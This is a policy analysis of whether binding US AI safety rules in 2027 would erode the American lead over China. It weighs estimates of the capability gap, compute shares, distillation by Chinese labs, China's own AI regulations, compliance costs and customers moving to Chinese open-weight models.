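The three bills have little chance of passing before the new Congress meets in January, when their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht had advised people who want AI legislation to prepare for the period right after the midterms, before the presidential primaries make compromise harder.

On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. With those numbers, united Democrats would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. But Democrats may not all agree. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) point out in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that many different types of Democrat won, with little consensus among them.

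A strong bill would therefore probably need Trump's signature. Hashim thought Trump might sign one, partly because AI companies were toning down their opposition and preparing for a possible Democratic president in 2028. Companies had earlier helped persuade Trump to delay a voluntary review, but if Hashim is right, their softer opposition could make it easier for Trump to sign a binding rule.

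## Whether binding rules would cost the United States its lead

If Congress takes up a binding AI bill in 2027, its opponents will probably say that it would delay American developers long enough for the United States to lose its lead over China. Whether they are right depends on how far ahead American developers are, how long the bill would delay them, and what China would do with the extra time. These are factual questions, and the answers don't depend on who profits from them.

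### How far ahead American models are

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American models, measured by public release date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that American companies made every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The Commerce Department's testing center placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind (CAISI 2026).

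Other estimates are lower. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to rank models whose weights anyone can download. The top-ranked model on December 3 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

Some estimates cover only skill at cyberattacks. Import AI (2026) quotes a July estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar lag for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

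| Source | What it compares | Type of test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | General | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | General, with some unpublished tests | About 8 months |
| AISI, quoted in Import AI | Open-weight and closed models, mid-2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4–7 months |
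| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Cyberattack skills | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, December 2026 | General | 3 months |

The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. V4 looked about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's tests. Developers can choose to report tests on which their model does well, and a model's training data may include the questions from a public test. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results. On a set of competition mathematics problems, V4 scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. But on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, similarly found that open-weight models were eight to 10 months behind on private tests but only four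 to six months behind on public ones.

The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and it fell another day behind each day after that. A measurement on release day will therefore always look better for China than one taken a month later.

Open-weight models are also an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones. Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only through its own servers, and some open-weight models are American. The best of those, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on December 3 and about three months behind the best Chinese open-weight model.

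Finally, a model can be strong in one field and weak in another. In July 2026 British and American government testers asked Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in Chrome. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that K3 never gained full control of a target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. But Moonshot improved quickly. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's newer model matched Anthropic's, released in June, in attacks on three new simulated networks.

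All these estimates leave out models that companies haven't released. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the American lead inside the laboratories could be longer or shorter than the public one.

The evidence supports Sacks's claim that the lead is a matter of months, but how much of that lead a rule would appear to use up depends heavily on the estimate chosen. If a 90-day review delayed an American release by the full 90 days, it would use up nearly all of a 93-day lead but only 37% of an eight-month one.

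### Chips and data centers

The American lead in computing power is much larger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A companion report from the same group estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

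US companies also spend far more than Chinese ones. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend $53 billion over three years.

The United States' sevenfold advantage in computing power has produced a lead of only a few months over China. Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, attributes this to more efficient Chinese models, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and the copying of American models' outputs. Following is also easier than leading, because the follower already knows what is possible.

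Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, compared China with a bloc of the United States and its partners. They found the bloc dominant in chips and cloud computing, China ahead in energy, and the two sides level in AI models. Their score for models includes how widely people use them as well as how well they perform, so a level score can be consistent with a Chinese lag of several months in performance.

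A rule on testing or releasing models would leave the US hardware advantage in place. Export controls affect it more directly. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with the companies those controls restrain, but Chan does not, and he agrees that the controls have slowed China in the short run. He also thinks they may speed up its chip industry in the long run. Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of the country's market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023.

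Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that export controls and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. If so, American policy toward China could lengthen the US lead by more than some safety rules would shorten it.

### How much Chinese progress comes from American models

If Chinese developers depend on distillation from American models, an American slowdown would slow them too. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, quotes a US official who said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap with China has narrowed. But two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

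Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which leave little doubt that distillation is common. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and built 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

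Anthropic has alleged copying on a much larger scale. Its disclosures add up to at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a paper from SCSP, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
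| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 |

These numbers don't closely match the quality of the companies' models. Moonshot makes the leading open-weight model, yet Anthropic attributes more than eight times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot. DeepSeek has the smallest total by far, but in May CAISI called its V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different periods and only one American company's models. A small number of well-chosen questions may also improve a model more than millions of ordinary ones.

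The timing also doesn't establish how much of China's progress came from distillation. On Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese models came closest to the best American ones in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The activity that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba took place between April and June 2026, though earlier copying may have gone unnoticed. SCSP accepts that test scores alone can't separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation.

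The Decoder, a technology news site, took Kimi K3's poor results on cyberattacks as support for the allegations. The public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with such attacks, so copying their answers might teach a model plenty about ordinary programming but little about exploiting flaws. But Moonshot could also have given hacking a lower priority than coding, and K3.1 Pro did much better only months later.

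The current gap between the United States and China matters less to a decision about slowing down than what the gap would become. In 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk that the warning about China jumping ahead if America slows down was "absolutely correct". *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own computing power, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and similar routes. If the United States slowed down, only the homegrown part would continue to grow at full speed.

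A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, both countries are improving at the same rate, and American developers then cut their speed in half. Let *h* be the share of Chinese progress that is homegrown, and suppose the rest also slows by half. China closes the gap at *h*/2 months of progress per month, so it catches up after 12/*h* months:

- If all Chinese progress is homegrown, China catches up in one year.
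- If half is homegrown, it takes two years.
- If a quarter is homegrown, it takes four years.

The last two figures probably make the slowdown look better than it would be, because Chinese developers could keep learning from American models already on the market, so their progress would not slow immediately. Still, a government that prevented unauthorized distillation and chip smuggling would have more time for safety work than one that only slowed its own companies.

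### Whether Beijing is trying to build superintelligence

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for AGI. They want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, scientific research and government services, and they put particular effort into robots and other physical uses. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment also thinks Beijing is more interested in spreading AI through the economy than in building superintelligence.

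The Chinese government's published targets fit this view. A 2025 plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, aims for AI agents, applications and devices to reach more than 70% of the economy by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Goujon and colleagues find these targets vague. But the targets are for how widely AI is used, and a country that cared only about reaching superintelligence first would have little reason to set them.

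Chinese companies don't all share the government's priorities. The founder of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) told employees in July 2026 that the company remained committed to AGI, and DeepSeek has the same goal. Goujon and colleagues conclude that China hasn't abandoned the frontier race. They expected it to match Anthropic's Mythos within months, and the British test results suggest that Moonshot soon came close, at least on cyberattacks.

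China's emphasis on adoption may also reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of ambition. A government that can't build the largest models has good reason to concentrate on using smaller ones well. Beijing is running what Chan calls a "Manhattan Project-like" program to make its own chips, and its latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American controls. If the program succeeds, Chinese leaders could pursue superintelligence, even if they don't want to now.

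The evidence that Beijing is racing to superintelligence is weak, but that doesn't refute the China argument, because several Chinese developers clearly would use a delay to catch up. Beijing's aims matter more for judging how much a delay would hurt the United States. If the contest is mainly over customers and factories, a few months' lead at the frontier may matter less than price, reliability and electricity supply. According to Chan, China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and no American safety rule would affect that.

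### China's own binding rules

China regulates AI, and some of its rules are stricter than anything in American federal law. Since 2022 companies have had to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. Since August 2023 companies offering generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to use lawfully obtained training data and prevent banned content. They must also pass a security assessment if the service could shape public opinion or mobilize people. In September 2025 China began requiring labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

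A 2024 technical standard sets out what a security assessment involves. The developer must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, including some that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those. Many of the banned subjects are political, such as attacks on the socialist system, but the list also covers discrimination, privacy and commercial violations.

The Chinese government enforces these rules. By March 2025, 346 generative AI services had registered with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator. For a public chatbot, registration works much like the prior approval that American executives call disastrous. In the first stage of a campaign that spring, the agency took action against more than 3,500 AI products.

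But China's rules serve a different purpose from the American safety bills. Sheehan identifies control of information as a central goal, although the algorithm rules also protect delivery workers and consumers. The 2023 rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they do little about dangers inside a laboratory. They also haven't produced strong protection against misuse. UK AISI / CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

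In November 2026 China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. This could bring Chinese rules closer to the American proposals. But the announcement is weak evidence of what will follow, since the State Council put a general AI law on its agenda in 2023 and again in 2024 without producing one in either year. Goujon and colleagues expect powerful hacking models to revive Beijing's interest in regulating frontier AI, but they also expect Beijing to try not to slow its own developers.

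China does regulate AI, but it has not yet required its developers to delay powerful models because of catastrophic risks. Its record shows that developers can stay within months of the frontier while following binding rules. It doesn't show whether they would have been closer without those rules, or whether tests for biological weapons or loss of control would take longer than tests for forbidden speech.

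### What compliance would cost

The best official estimate of the burden of a federal AI safety rule is for one that never took effect. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the reporting duty in Biden's executive order. Companies would have reported every quarter on training runs and very large computing clusters. The department estimated that this would take all the companies combined 5,000 hours a year.

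At an assumed $200 an hour for engineers and lawyers, that comes to $1 million a year. If ten companies shared the burden equally, each would pay $100,000. Altman has said that GPT-4, a model from 2023, cost more than $100 million to train:

$100,000 ÷ $100 million = 0.1%

Even if the department's estimate was ten times too low, reporting would have cost 1% of that training budget. Newer models can cost much more to train, which makes the share smaller.

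The cost of state laws to companies is harder to estimate, because a legislature's fiscal analysis usually covers only what a bill will cost the state. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about critical incidents, normally within 15 days. It caps fines at $1 million per violation. Developers don't need approval to release a model, so the law's direct cost to them is mostly staff time.

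A more pessimistic assumption is that a state law costs a company $20 million a year. That is 0.025% of Microsoft's AI capital spending in 2025, which Chan puts at about $80 billion. If all 50 states passed such laws and each required separate work, the total would be $1 billion a year, which is 1.25% of Microsoft's spending but half the budget of a developer that spends $2 billion a year. This case is extreme because companies can reuse most of a safety report, but it explains why a smaller developer might fear conflicting state laws more than Microsoft does.

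Delay could cost a company far more than paperwork would. The figures below are illustrative and assume a new model that costs $1 billion to train and would bring in an extra $300 million a month.

| Effect of the rule | Cost to the company | Multiple of the paperwork cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only | $100,000 a year | 1 |
| Release 30 days late | $300 million in lost sales | 3,000 |
| Release blocked permanently | $1 billion in training, plus all future sales | At least 10,000 |

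Companies thus have good reason to oppose delays and blocked releases most strongly, and an estimate of reporting hours doesn't address that concern. The table may overstate the cost of a delay, since some customers will wait and buy later. A company may also recover some of the value of a blocked model by repairing it or using what it learned to train the next one.

A delayed release can hurt a company more than it hurts the country, because it reduces the company's sales but need not slow its research. Blocking a dangerous model may also prevent losses to other people that exceed the developer's. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that fears that regulation would hinder AI are overblown, because many firms have already developed good practices for governing it. His argument applies better to risk assessments and monitoring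 than to a power to block a finished model.

The December 2026 bills differ in the same way. Evaluation under the revised FRONTIER Act could be quick if companies already run similar tests. Government approval under the MONITOR Act could delay releases, depending on how many examiners the regulator has. The SAFE AI draft would let the regulator limit the speed of development. That could shrink the US lead even if compliance required no paperwork, and the size of the loss would depend heavily on how much of China's progress is homegrown.

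### Whether improvised restrictions drove customers to Chinese models

The lack of settled rules may also weaken the US lead. In August 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats wrote to the administration about its June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. They argued that customers who can lose a model without notice will delay using American AI or keep a foreign alternative ready (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*). Without consistent policy, they said, customers "would be incentivized to migrate" to foreign vendors, including Chinese ones.

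Kerry reports that a senior European Union official called the Anthropic cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance programs in 2013, argues that in both cases the United States treated allies as adversaries and encouraged them to look for other suppliers. But about 46 countries were already paying for their own AI projects in 2026, and a government that distrusts American companies may prefer a European model to a Chinese one.

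American companies had begun using Chinese models before the June restrictions. Chan testified in April that Airbnb's customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, described as fast, capable and inexpensive. Chinese models had also overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Events in June can't explain either development, though they may have strengthened the trend.

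Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gioino that companies choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and because engineers can adapt them to particular jobs, reasons he said the senators had missed. DoorDash, for example, plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and give routine analysis to Chinese models. If DoorDash were mainly worried about a government shutdown, it would have more reason to move its critical work away from American providers than to move its routine work.

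Price is a convincing explanation when the alternative is a top American model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on a general index at 60% of the price, though Mozilla promotes open software and so has a reason to stress this. Price is less convincing when the alternative is a small American model. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which has similar abilities, and found that DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. A customer who wanted only a cheap model of that quality could often have bought an American one for about the same amount.

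Openness helps explain why some still choose the Chinese model. A company that downloads the weights can adapt the model, run it on its own computers and keep its data private. It can also keep using the model if either government objects, so unpredictable policy is one reason openness matters. Goujon and colleagues list access that can't be revoked as one of the attractions of open models, and think the Anthropic shutdown made people more aware of it.

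Chinese suppliers aren't fully dependable either. Bresnick said there was already talk in China of denying foreigners access to the most advanced models. A company with downloaded weights could keep using its current version but might get no more updates.

Unpredictable intervention therefore looks like a smaller cause of switching than price and openness, but the evidence doesn't show how much smaller. A better test would compare how quickly customers switched before and after June 12, 2026, separating those who lost access to Fable 5 from those who had never used it.

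If customers care most about price and openness, a clear federal rule would win back only some of them. It could drive others away if its tests discouraged American developers from publishing weights, since the best American open model is already months behind its Chinese rival. Chan suggests paying American developers to produce open models, and Bresnick also wants them to compete on openness and cost. Neither proposal requires the government to give up safety testing.
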